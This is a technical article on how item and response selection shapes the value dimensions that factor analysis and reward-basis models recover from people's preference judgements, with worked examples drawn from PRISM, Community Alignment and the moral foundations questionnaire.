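# How the choice of prompts and items shapes the value dimensions found in human disagreement

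## How value dimensions are computed from disagreement

A value dimension is an axis along which people differ in what they favour. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they compute it from many judgements. Psychologists have done this with questionnaires, political scientists with voting records and, more recently, AI researchers with people's choices between answers that language models wrote. In a well-known example, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, vary mainly along two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, later used both axes to study which chatbot answers people prefer.

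Value dimensions are always computed from a set of people's judgments of a set of items. An item is a statement, a question, or a prompt (the text a user sends to a language model) with its candidate responses. Researchers choose the items or the procedure that produces them, and the dimensions can only reflect contrasts that those items contain. The same people may therefore yield different dimensions when they judge different items. Researchers have long asked how much this matters in practice for questionnaires, but only fairly recently for AI preference data.

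### From a table of answers to an axis

Suppose four people rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The numbers are invented.

| | Faith should guide public life | Divorce is usually acceptable | Children should learn obedience first | The state should guarantee jobs | Friendship matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
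| Carla | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Dan | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Anna and Dan disagree about faith, divorce and obedience. Ben and Carla disagree in the same pattern, but less sharply. Someone who knew a fifth person's view on faith could make a fair guess at her view on divorce, so one number per person can replace these three columns, placing people in the order Anna, Ben, Carla, Dan. The jobs column follows a different pattern, with Anna and Dan on the same side even though they are opposites on religion. The friendship column doesn't distinguish between any of the four.

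The factor model puts this into symbols:

$$x_{ij} = m_j + w_{i1}\ell_{j1} + w_{i2}\ell_{j2} + \dots + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s response to item $j$, and $m_j$ is the average response to that item. The user weight $w_{i1}$ is the person's position on the first dimension, and the loading $\ell_{j1}$ measures how strongly the item separates people along that dimension. Their product moves the prediction up or down from the average. Each further dimension adds another such product, and the noise term $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. The basis is the small set of dimensions from which everyone's answers are built up in this way.

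Principal component analysis is the most common way to get weights and loadings from a table. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on microbial genes, gives the standard definition, in which the first component is the weighted combination of columns with the greatest variance, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix, sorted by eigenvalue.

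In the table above, the squared deviations from each column's average add up to 28. The first component accounts for 23.7 of this total, or 85 per cent. Its loadings are 0.65 for faith, −0.65 for divorce, 0.40 for obedience and zero for the other two statements. The user weights are 2.99 for Anna, 1.69 for Ben, −1.69 for Carla and −2.99 for Dan. The model's prediction for Anna on faith is the column average of 3 plus 2.99 × 0.65, or about 4.9, compared with her actual answer of 5. The second component consists of the jobs statement alone and accounts for 14 per cent, leaving about 1 per cent.

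Readers name each dimension from the wording of the items that load heavily on it, because the calculation supplies no names. If faith and divorce have large loadings on the first axis, for example, a reader will call it "religious against secular". Analysts of legislatures work the same way. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, points out that the parameter describing how sharply a vote divides legislators is equivalent to a factor loading, and that researchers use these parameters to interpret a dimension.

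The components also depend on the units of the ratings. Multiplying the jobs ratings by three makes the jobs statement the first component, with 36 units of squared deviation against 23.7, even though no one's opinion has changed. *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper, explains that analyzing the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix avoids this sensitivity because it first puts all the variables on a common scale.

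### From ratings to choices between answers

Data about language models usually take another form. A person sees a prompt with two or more candidate responses and picks the one she prefers. To turn choices into numbers, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every response a score, or reward, $r$, and makes the probability of choosing response $a$ over response $b$ depend on the gap between the two:

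$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

When two items have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. An item with a one-point lead has a 73 per cent probability, and an item with a two-point lead has 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, choices determine the rewards up to an added constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.

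A single set of rewards describes only one taste. To describe many, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table much like Anna's and Dan's, with a row for each user and a column for each possible item. Each cell holds the reward that the user attaches to the item. Bose and colleagues assume that this table, $P$, is the product of two much smaller ones, $P = WR$, where $W$ holds a few weights per user and $R$ holds a few basis rewards per item. There are far too many possible prompts and responses to list as columns, so they replace the columns with a numerical description of each item.

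Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the result most compactly:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

A pretrained model computes the embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of numbers (4,096 in LoRe's experiments), from prompt $x$ and response $y$. Responses with similar content or style tend to have similar embeddings. The matrix $V$ is the shared basis, and each of its $K$ columns is a direction in embedding space that represents one way responses can differ. The $K$ numbers in $w_u$ are user $u$'s weights on those directions. When user $u$ compares responses $y^+$ and $y^-$, the calculation needs only the difference between their embeddings, $\Delta = e(x,y^+) - e(x,y^-)$. The Bradley–Terry probability that she prefers $y^+$ is $\sigma(\Delta^\top V w_u)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function in the formula above.

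LoRe corresponds closely to the factor model. The $K$ numbers in $\Delta^\top V$ are the loadings of the pair of responses, and the user weights play the same role in both models. LoRe has no explicit counterpart to the item average, the part of a judgement that everyone shares. Eldagla and colleagues restore this average by splitting each user's weights into a common part and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$.

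LoRe's fitting procedure adjusts $V$ and all the user weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps $V$ fixed and estimates only that user's weights, which takes a handful of choices. No weight can be negative, and each user's weights must add up to one. With one column, all users must therefore have the same preferences, and two people with opposite tastes need two columns pointing in opposite directions. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes were set in advance. LoRe predicted 51 per cent of held-out choices correctly with one column, which is chance level, and 89 per cent with two. Their own model, which permits negative weights, reached 89 per cent with one. The number of columns in a basis is therefore not a count of the ways people disagree. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a preprocessing fault affected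 LoRe's published accuracies.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure but don't restrict the signs. They write a user's reward as $\lambda_i^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\lambda_i$ holds the user's weights and $\phi$ is a neural network that outputs a few basis rewards. Fitting both at once is unstable, so they start with a singular value decomposition (closely related to principal component analysis) of the table of users by response pairs, then refine the result by maximum likelihood. To test whether the method recovers meaningful axes, they had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length. GPT-4 then labelled the recovered axes, and several labels, including "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the original attributes. This is good evidence that the method can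 find differences between people when they exist.

In their test on 28 volunteers, responses adjusted to each volunteer's estimated weights beat GPT-4o's ordinary responses 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 57 to 77. This result is harder to interpret because the basis came from the simulated users, so the weights could not represent anything a volunteer cared about outside that basis.

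Researchers can even compute "preference dimensions" without information about who chose what. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, pooled 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one and ran principal component analysis on the differences $z$. The covariance matrix averages the products $zz^\top$. Reversing a choice turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves that product unchanged, so the choices have no influence on the axes, apart from the step that centres the data. The axes describe how the responses in the dataset differ from one another. Luo and colleagues use choices later, to weight the axes for a particular user.

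Such axes can still be useful. In a test on humour, one axis matched 96 per cent of the labels, compared with 69 per cent for a conventionally trained reward model. However, this axis was the best of a hundred, chosen after all of them had been scored.

### Why single axes are not unique

A single column of a fitted basis $V$ can't be read as one of people's values, because other bases give the same predictions. For any invertible $K$-by-$K$ matrix $R$, replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every user's weights $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$ leaves every reward and every predicted choice unchanged, since $(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = Vw_u$.

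Suppose the first column of a basis rewards formality and the second rewards brevity, and one person has weights (3, 1) and another (1, 3). If the columns are replaced with their sum and difference, the same two people have weights (2, 1) and (2, −1). Under the original columns, both people want both things in different proportions, while under the new ones they agree completely about one value and take opposite sides on the other. Both descriptions fit every choice either person could make equally well.

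Every such change preserves both the space spanned by the columns and each person's total direction, $Vw_u$. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only total directions. They note that a suitable $R$ can make a single column resemble a named concept to any degree without changing any prediction.

Even a total direction is limited by the comparisons used to estimate it. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a user's weights on predefined reward scores from the user's choices. They show that these choices carry no direct information about directions that the compared pairs do not span. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally formal, even a thousand choices leave the estimated weight on formality where the analyst's starting assumptions put it.

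Identifying individual axes requires a convention. Principal component analysis requires orthogonal axes and orders them by variance. This determines the axes except for their signs, which are arbitrary. *Seven confluence principles* notes another exception: when two components have equal eigenvalues, any rotation of the pair is equally good. LoRe's rule about positive weights excludes many alternative bases. When Eldagla and colleagues need axes, they take the principal axes of the users' deviations from the shared direction and then apply varimax, a rotation that favours loadings that are either large or close to zero. These conventions make the axes definite, but they are not evidence that people's values divide up that way.

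### Two datasets of choices

Fitting user weights requires a record of who chose what, and two public datasets provide one on a large scale.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject and some on their values or controversial issues. They saw up to four responses at a time, drawn from 21 language models, and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses. Zhang and colleagues count these as 27,172 comparisons, with a median of 19 per person. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

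Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per person. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four candidate responses, which a model had mostly generated to differ from one another, where PRISM's models had answered independently. Some prompts were the annotators' own and others came from the researchers. (The figure of 15,000 participants that sometimes accompanies the dataset belongs to a separate survey in the same paper.)

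Community Alignment and PRISM differ most in how many people judged the same prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so a table of people by prompts would have one entry per column, and no two people could be compared on the same prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore could not use PRISM as it was, and added synthetic judgements until each prompt had 50. LoRe instead treats items with similar embeddings as similar, so its comparisons between people depend on the embedding.

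So far, these datasets have yielded little evidence of personal value differences. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to 200 annotators from Community Alignment and then removed every personal deviation, accuracy on held-out choices changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, too, a person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as a stranger's did. The method can detect personal taste, since on simulated users with planted tastes the person's own direction did better than a stranger's by 40 points. Eldagla and colleagues rightly add that it could have missed weaker preferences or preferences encoded in some other way.

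These people may want much the same from a chatbot, or they may want different things but have seen responses that did not differ in the ways they care about. The same uncertainty applies to a basis with many dimensions. Removing the jobs statement from the invented table eliminates the second dimension, even though the views of Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan have not changed. Interpreting any recovered basis therefore requires asking which parts come from the people and which from the items.

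## What a set of items can and cannot measure

A preference dataset comes about in three steps. Someone supplies a prompt, one or more language models usually supply the candidate responses, and a person picks one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of each record as a product with one factor per step:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

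Here $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the candidate responses, and the label $y$ records which response the person preferred. The three factors are the distributions of prompts, responses and labels. Dataset designers largely control the first two, and people's judgements of the responses affect only the third.

A preference is measurable if the feature it concerns differs between $r_A$ and $r_B$ in at least some items, since choices could then reveal it. A measurable preference is expressed if the feature also predicts the label. For example, if some pairs in a dataset contain one secular and one religious answer, a preference between the two is measurable, and people who tend to pick the secular answer have expressed a preference for it. If both answers are secular in some pairs and both are religious in the rest, the dataset can't measure this preference, even though it contains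 plenty of religious text.

A loading of zero can therefore mean either that people agreed or that the item gave them no chance to disagree. The friendship statement in the invented table is an example of the first, since all four people could have disagreed but didn't. A pair of equally secular answers, which has a loading of zero on religion, is an example of the second. A researcher has to examine the items to tell the two cases apart.

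### A value on which no options differ

The limit Shen and colleagues found for one user's weights also applies to differences between people. Suppose two people differ only in how much they value religious language, and the candidate responses within every item contain equal amounts of it. Both people then have the same reward gaps, and so the same choice probabilities, on every item. No method can tell them apart from their choices alone, however many such items they answer.

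Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Suppose Anna has a weight of 2 on religious language, Dan has a weight of −2, and both have a weight of 1 on practical advice. They first see two secular responses, one of which contains one more unit of practical advice. The pair's loading on religious language is zero, so the reward gap is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for Anna and −2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for Dan. Each picks the more practical response with a probability of 73 per cent. If one unit of religious language is added to that response, Anna's gap rises to 3 and Dan's falls to −1, and their probabilities of picking it become 95 and 27 per cent. Their weights on religious language differed from the start, but this affects their choices only when the two responses differ in religious language.

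In real datasets a contrast is more often rare than absent. A single comparison adds $P(1-P)d^2$ to the statistical information about a person's weight, where $P$ is the choice probability and $d$ is the pair's loading. The standard error of the weight is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The median person in Community Alignment makes 67 choices. If all of them are near even odds and $d = 1$ in every pair, the standard error is about 0.24. If only three pairs differ on the value, so that $d = 0$ in the other 64, it is about 1.15, which is too large to distinguish one person's weight of 1 from zero.

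The argument covers only what a method can learn from choices. A researcher who knows from another survey that religious people tend to like formal language could use a person's taste for formality to guess at their religiosity. The guess may be right, but it relies on the other survey. Written comments can also provide information that choices don't. Annotators explained their choices in 44 per cent of Community Alignment's comparisons, and someone could write that she wanted a mention of faith when none of the responses contained one.

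### The answers that language models offer

This matters more in practice if ordinary ways of generating responses leave out contrasts that people care about. Zhang and colleagues used the two Inglehart–Welzel axes to investigate whether they do before building Community Alignment.

The researchers began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a blog headline or for advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each prompt came with four responses. The researchers had picked three by hand from a model's output, one for each pole of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the Inglehart–Welzel axes, and the rest concerned gender roles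 or individualism versus collectivism.

Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one response to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A participant's position on an axis was the average of these scores. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

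Zhang and colleagues take this spread as evidence that people's preferences vary widely, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each person's position rests on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two axes, or seven per axis if the axes had equal shares. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default response. That response usually leaned towards the secular-rational or self-expression pole, which gave that pole two of the four options. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, so the average American has about three scored choices per axis. Someone who made three choices at random among the hand-picked responses would get a position with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a population with no relevant values would spread out around the midpoint. Comparing each person's positions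 on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. On the hand-picked responses, its classifications matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the axis. In English, almost all the models had average scores in the quadrant that combines secular-rational with self-expression values. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

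To compare models with people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both axes. Noise in the human scores affects this figure. If the lowest model scores were exactly at the midpoint, about 40 per cent of people would qualify even if they made their three choices per axis at random. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how many people want answers that models don't give. The finding that the models' own answers cluster on one side doesn't depend on the survey scores.

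For a preference dataset, the composition of each set of candidates matters more than a model's average. Most datasets use temperature sampling, which draws each candidate independently at random from a model. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. On average across the models, a set of four such candidates contained at least one traditional response for 15 per cent of prompts and at least one survival response for 30 per cent. Higher temperatures did not reliably increase these shares. A model can vary its wording widely while expressing the same values.

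Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely to appear. They implemented it with a single instruction asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The instruction didn't name the Inglehart–Welzel values, yet coverage rose from 15 to 60 per cent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 per cent for survival values.

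A rough calculation shows why independent draws do so badly. If every draw has the same chance $q$ of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one traditional response with probability $1-(1-q)^4$. Coverage of 15 per cent therefore implies a $q$ of about 4 per cent. At that rate, reaching 60 per cent would take 23 independent candidates per prompt, far more than a person can sensibly compare.

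### Three versions of PRISM

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a training method can learn a value from each kind of candidate set. They took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three datasets that differ only in their responses. The first keeps PRISM's original responses from 21 models. The second has four responses sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The third has four responses that the same model generated together under the diversity instruction.

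GPT-4o then labeled the responses by simulating a person who cares about a single value. For tradition, for example, it compared the responses in pairs, and the one it judged most traditional became the chosen response. The researchers repeated this for secular-rational, self-expression and survival values.

They used the labels to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, by four methods. Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen responses as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the chosen responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives rewards according to the judge's verdicts. The measure of success was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge found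 the steered model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's, so that 50 per cent means no change. With DPO, the smaller model reached these win rates, in per cent:

| Target value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |
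| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70 to 90 per cent, but the full results are more uneven. Independently drawn candidates were enough to teach the models some self-expression values, as the table shows. Even with negatively correlated candidates, supervised fine-tuning towards secular-rational values reached only 55 to 57 per cent, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Still, negatively correlated candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where they reached 43 per cent and PRISM's original responses reached 49.

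The labelling procedure explains why learning failed. When the judge found responses equal on the target value, the researchers broke the tie arbitrarily. If four responses are equally secular, chance determines which one is labelled "most traditional", and a model can't learn the value from such labels.

The GRPO results are a less clean comparison than the DPO results. Some models trained on independent draws towards traditional or survival values collapsed into refusals, and a few answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, which by itself keeps the win rate near 50 per cent. For DPO on the smaller model, they used the same penalty with all three datasets.

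On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge scored 85.8 per cent for the traditional–secular axis and 78.3 per cent for the survival–self-expression axis. Because the same judge labelled the data and graded the results for all three datasets, its errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between them. The more important limit is that the experiment used no human choices. GPT-4o chose by one value alone in every comparison, whereas a person also cares about accuracy, length and much else. The experiment therefore shows which preferences a method could learn from a given set of responses if someone held them strongly, but not which dimensions would emerge from people's disagreement.

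### Finding measurable preferences before anyone chooses

Zhang and colleagues could look for a missing contrast because they had named it in advance. Movva and colleagues' method lists the contrasts in a dataset without requiring anyone to name them beforehand. Like Luo and colleagues' method, it starts from the difference between the embeddings of two responses. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from a short list of features. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for any one pair. A feature's sign indicates which response has more of it.

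Each feature starts as a list of numbers. To name it, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model sees only this description and marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the feature if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. These steps use no labels, so they produce a list of measurable preferences before anyone pays annotators. A logistic regression then tests which features predict people's choices, adjusting for response length.

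Principal components of the same differences are harder to put into words. When Movva and colleagues applied the same naming test to them, an average of 4.9 out of 32 passed, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features. Some evidence also suggests that the features correspond to reasons people recognize. In a sample of written explanations from Community Alignment, a language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the annotator's stated reason in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random.

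The list is not complete, however. Community Alignment yielded 24 distinct measurable preferences with 32 features and 72 with 128 features. A contrast missing from the shorter list may still exist in the data, so the method is better at showing that a contrast is present than at proving that it is absent.

Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. Annotators in both received the same instruction, to talk to the model about something that reflected their values. Yet PRISM's responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered. On abortion, for instance, one response would give substantive information and another would decline to answer. Community Alignment's responses were fairly uniform in style but differed in content and values, such as whether they raised environmental issues or offered practical steps rather than advice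 about mindset.

Movva and colleagues think the two datasets' sampling methods probably explain this contrast. But the prompts also differed. The model that wrote Community Alignment's ready-made prompts had instructions to avoid politics, human rights and health, among other subjects. The three versions of PRISM are better evidence about sampling because they hold the prompts fixed.

An expressed preference can also depend on the prompts. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so people were rejecting digressions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the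 left. With other prompts the same feature might have no effect or the opposite one, and some preferences do reverse between datasets.

An expressed preference in this sense is an average over all annotators, so it does not measure the differences between people that a value dimension requires. If half the annotators favour religious language and half dislike it just as strongly, the average effect is zero even though the disagreement is large. Movva and colleagues therefore also estimate a separate effect for each annotator, $\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$, where $\beta_j$ is the average effect of feature $j$ and $\tau_j$ measures how much that effect varies between annotators.

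In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature by far was prose instead of lists, with a $\tau$ of 0.42. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred prose. The feature "offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of concrete, practical details" had an average effect of −0.26 and a $\tau$ of 0.21, which implies that about 11 per cent of annotators favoured it. Its effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics.

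This result provides some of the evidence that the experiment with GPT-4o could not, because real people, choosing among negatively correlated responses, disagreed about something close to the traditional–secular axis. However, the feature mixes spirituality with a lack of practical detail, so part of the disagreement may be about usefulness. Estimating each annotator's taste for prose or lists improved the prediction of held-out choices by only about one per cent. Personal directions similarly added little when Eldagla and colleagues tested them on the same dataset.

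### When fairness became two dimensions

Psychologists met the same problem with questionnaires. Moral foundations theory proposed that people's moral judgements rest on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and its standard questionnaire measured these with 30 items. Critics objected that fairness can mean equal shares or rewards in proportion to contribution. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, wrote new items for each meaning. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

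The old fairness questionnaire largely missed Americans' views on merit. Atari and colleagues first tried the new items on 840 people in the United States and India. Among the Americans, the old fairness score had a correlation of 0.47 with being upset by income inequality and 0.34 with wanting everyone to earn the same, but 0.00 with believing that harder workers should end up with more money and −0.12 with believing that skilled people deserve higher pay. In India the same four correlations were 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.09, so the old score was only weakly related to views on either equality or merit there.

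In the next round, 971 people in the United States, India and Iran answered a revised set of items. In a factor analysis of 73 of these items, 13 items about merit and deserved reward or punishment formed a separate factor, with loadings from 0.40 to 0.80.

The items made the distinction between equality and merit measurable but did not create it, even though the researchers wrote them to separate the two ideas. Respondents' answers determined whether two dimensions appeared. If everyone who favoured equality had also rejected merit, both sets of items would have fallen on a single axis with opposite signs. Atari and colleagues stress that the two are not ends of one scale, since a person can want pay to follow effort and still want less inequality.

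The total number of dimensions is less certain. The statistical procedure for choosing the number of factors gave between five and seven, depending on the settings, and Atari and colleagues used six, as their revised theory predicted. Loyalty may also split into separate dimensions. Items about one's country loaded between 0.55 and 0.93 on a common factor, while an item about standing by relatives who do wrong loaded only 0.11 on it. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, cite recent evidence for separate group and country loyalties and plan to test a seven-factor version.

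Repeating the old questionnaire could not have settled whether to divide fairness, because its items barely measured merit. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports that the original five factors were stable across 30 societies, whereas *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, describes a study of 27 countries in which the five-factor model failed. Even perfect stability would not be evidence against dividing fairness, since a structure can recur in every country simply because researchers everywhere ask the same questions.

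### Where the Inglehart–Welzel axes come from

The same reasoning applies to the axes that Zhang and colleagues used as their benchmark. Inglehart and Welzel derived them by factor analysis from selected questions in the World Values Survey, including how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and how proud the respondent is of their country. Different questions might have produced different axes, so faulting a preference dataset for failing to reproduce these ones may seem circular.

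The objection doesn't affect the negative result. To show that a dataset has a blind spot, one needs only a contrast that matters to some people and that the candidate responses rarely contain. The contrast doesn't have to be fundamental or rank first in a factor analysis. Zhang and colleagues make this point and acknowledge that the two axes don't cover all human values.

The objection does limit the positive result, because better coverage of four Inglehart–Welzel values does not guarantee better coverage of animal welfare, privacy or any other value that nobody checked. Asking a language model for "diverse values" also means that the model determines which values count as diverse.

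Zhang and colleagues had some evidence that the axes matter for chatbots. In an exploratory study, about 200 people in each of the five countries judged prepared responses and wrote the answers they would have liked to receive. The researchers sorted these written answers by the values they reflected, and the two axes stood out among the four value dimensions they had taken from earlier research. Open answers are a good safeguard because people can raise values that no prepared response contains. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers accept that they may have missed other dimensions.

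The large survey suggests that how well the axes separate countries depends on the items. In the World Values Survey, the axes account for much of the difference between countries, but on the 60 chatbot prompts the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because requests for travel tips and blog headlines rarely involve God or abortion. Random variation from so few scored choices per person would also make the countries look more alike. Giving the same respondents both the survey questions and the chatbot prompts, with enough of each to measure individuals reliably, would help distinguish the two explanations.

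## How the mix of items sets the order and direction of the dimensions

People's choices can reveal a contrast that appears in only a few items, but the resulting dimension may rank last, merge with the dimension for another value, or be indistinguishable from noise. Which of these happens depends largely on the item mix, the share of items that probe each value.

### How strong a dimension looks

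Take the factor model with a single dimension, $x_{ij} = m_j + w_i\ell_j + e_{ij}$, and suppose that the noise is unrelated from one item to the next. Items $j$ and $k$ then vary together only because people's weights vary:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = s^2\,\ell_j\ell_k$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the weights across people. An item's own variance also includes the noise variance $\psi$. If $\ell$ is the list of all the loadings and $I$ is the identity matrix, the covariance matrix of the items is $C = s^2\ell\ell^\top + \psi I$. Multiplying it by $\ell$ gives

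$$C\ell = \Big(s^2\sum_j \ell_j^2 + \psi\Big)\,\ell$$

The product is a multiple of $\ell$, so $\ell$ is an eigenvector of $C$ and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Principal component analysis ranks dimensions by their eigenvalues. Without the noise, the eigenvalue is $s^2 \times \sum_j \ell_j^2$, which measures the strength of the signal. The first factor is how much people differ on the dimension, and the second is how heavily the items probe it.

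With several dimensions, the matrix becomes $C = L\Sigma L^\top + \psi I$, where $L$ has one column of loadings per dimension and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of people's weights. If the weights are uncorrelated and each item probes only one value, the formula for the signal applies to each dimension separately. For choices between responses, $L = DV$, where each row of $D$ is the embedding difference of one response pair. The reward gaps have covariance $DV\Sigma V^\top D^\top$, in which $V\Sigma V^\top$ describes people's disagreements and $D$ depends only on the dataset.

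Suppose people's weights have a variance of 1 on tradition and 4 on risk tolerance, and each of 100 items measures one of the two with a loading of 0.5. Each item then contributes 0.25 to the sum of squared loadings.

| Tradition items | Risk items | Tradition signal | Risk signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |

With 90 tradition items, tradition comes first and accounts for 69 per cent of the signal, even though people differ much more in risk tolerance. With 50 items on each value, tradition comes second and accounts for 20 per cent. With 80 tradition items, the two signals are equal, so the calculation returns an arbitrary mixture of tradition and risk tolerance. The people are the same in all three cases, so the share of variance that a dimension "explains" is a poor measure of how deeply people disagree about it.

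The formula squares each loading, so one item with a loading of 1 counts as much as four with a loading of 0.5. A few response pairs with stark contrasts can therefore outweigh many with mild ones.

Analysing correlations instead of covariances doesn't remove the effect of item counts. If the noise variance is 1, the order in the example still reverses between the 90/10 and 50/50 mixes, and the tie moves from 80 tradition items to 71. A researcher could average each person's answers within each group of items before comparing the groups, but this requires knowing in advance which items measure which value. Eldagla and colleagues compute their axes from people's estimated weights in embedding space, so item counts don't multiply the variance directly, though they still affect how precisely the data determine each weight.

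### How two values become one axis

The item mix can also change what an axis means. Suppose tradition and caution are independent in the population, each with a variance of 1. Someone asks a chatbot what to do after university. One response recommends a steady job near her parents, and the other recommends starting a company abroad. Choosing the steady job expresses both tradition and caution, so the pair has a loading of 0.5 on each.

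If all 100 items have this form, a person's values affect her answers only through the sum of her two weights. The analysis finds only one axis, with a signal of 50. A very traditional person who loves risk looks the same as a very secular person who avoids it. A reader might call the axis "conservatism" and conclude that traditional people tend to be cautious, although the two values are unrelated.

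Now suppose one response recommends taking over the family farm with borrowed money and the other recommends a secure government job in a distant city. This pair sets tradition against caution. If every item does so, the only axis is the difference between the weights people give to the two values. More participants would not separate the values in either case, because no item varies one without the other.

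A small number of bundled items can be enough to turn the axes. Suppose that 45 items probe only tradition, 45 probe only caution and 10 bundle them. Because both values have a variance of 1, the signals are the eigenvalues of the small matrix

$$L^\top L = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}55 & 10\\ 10 & 55\end{pmatrix}$$

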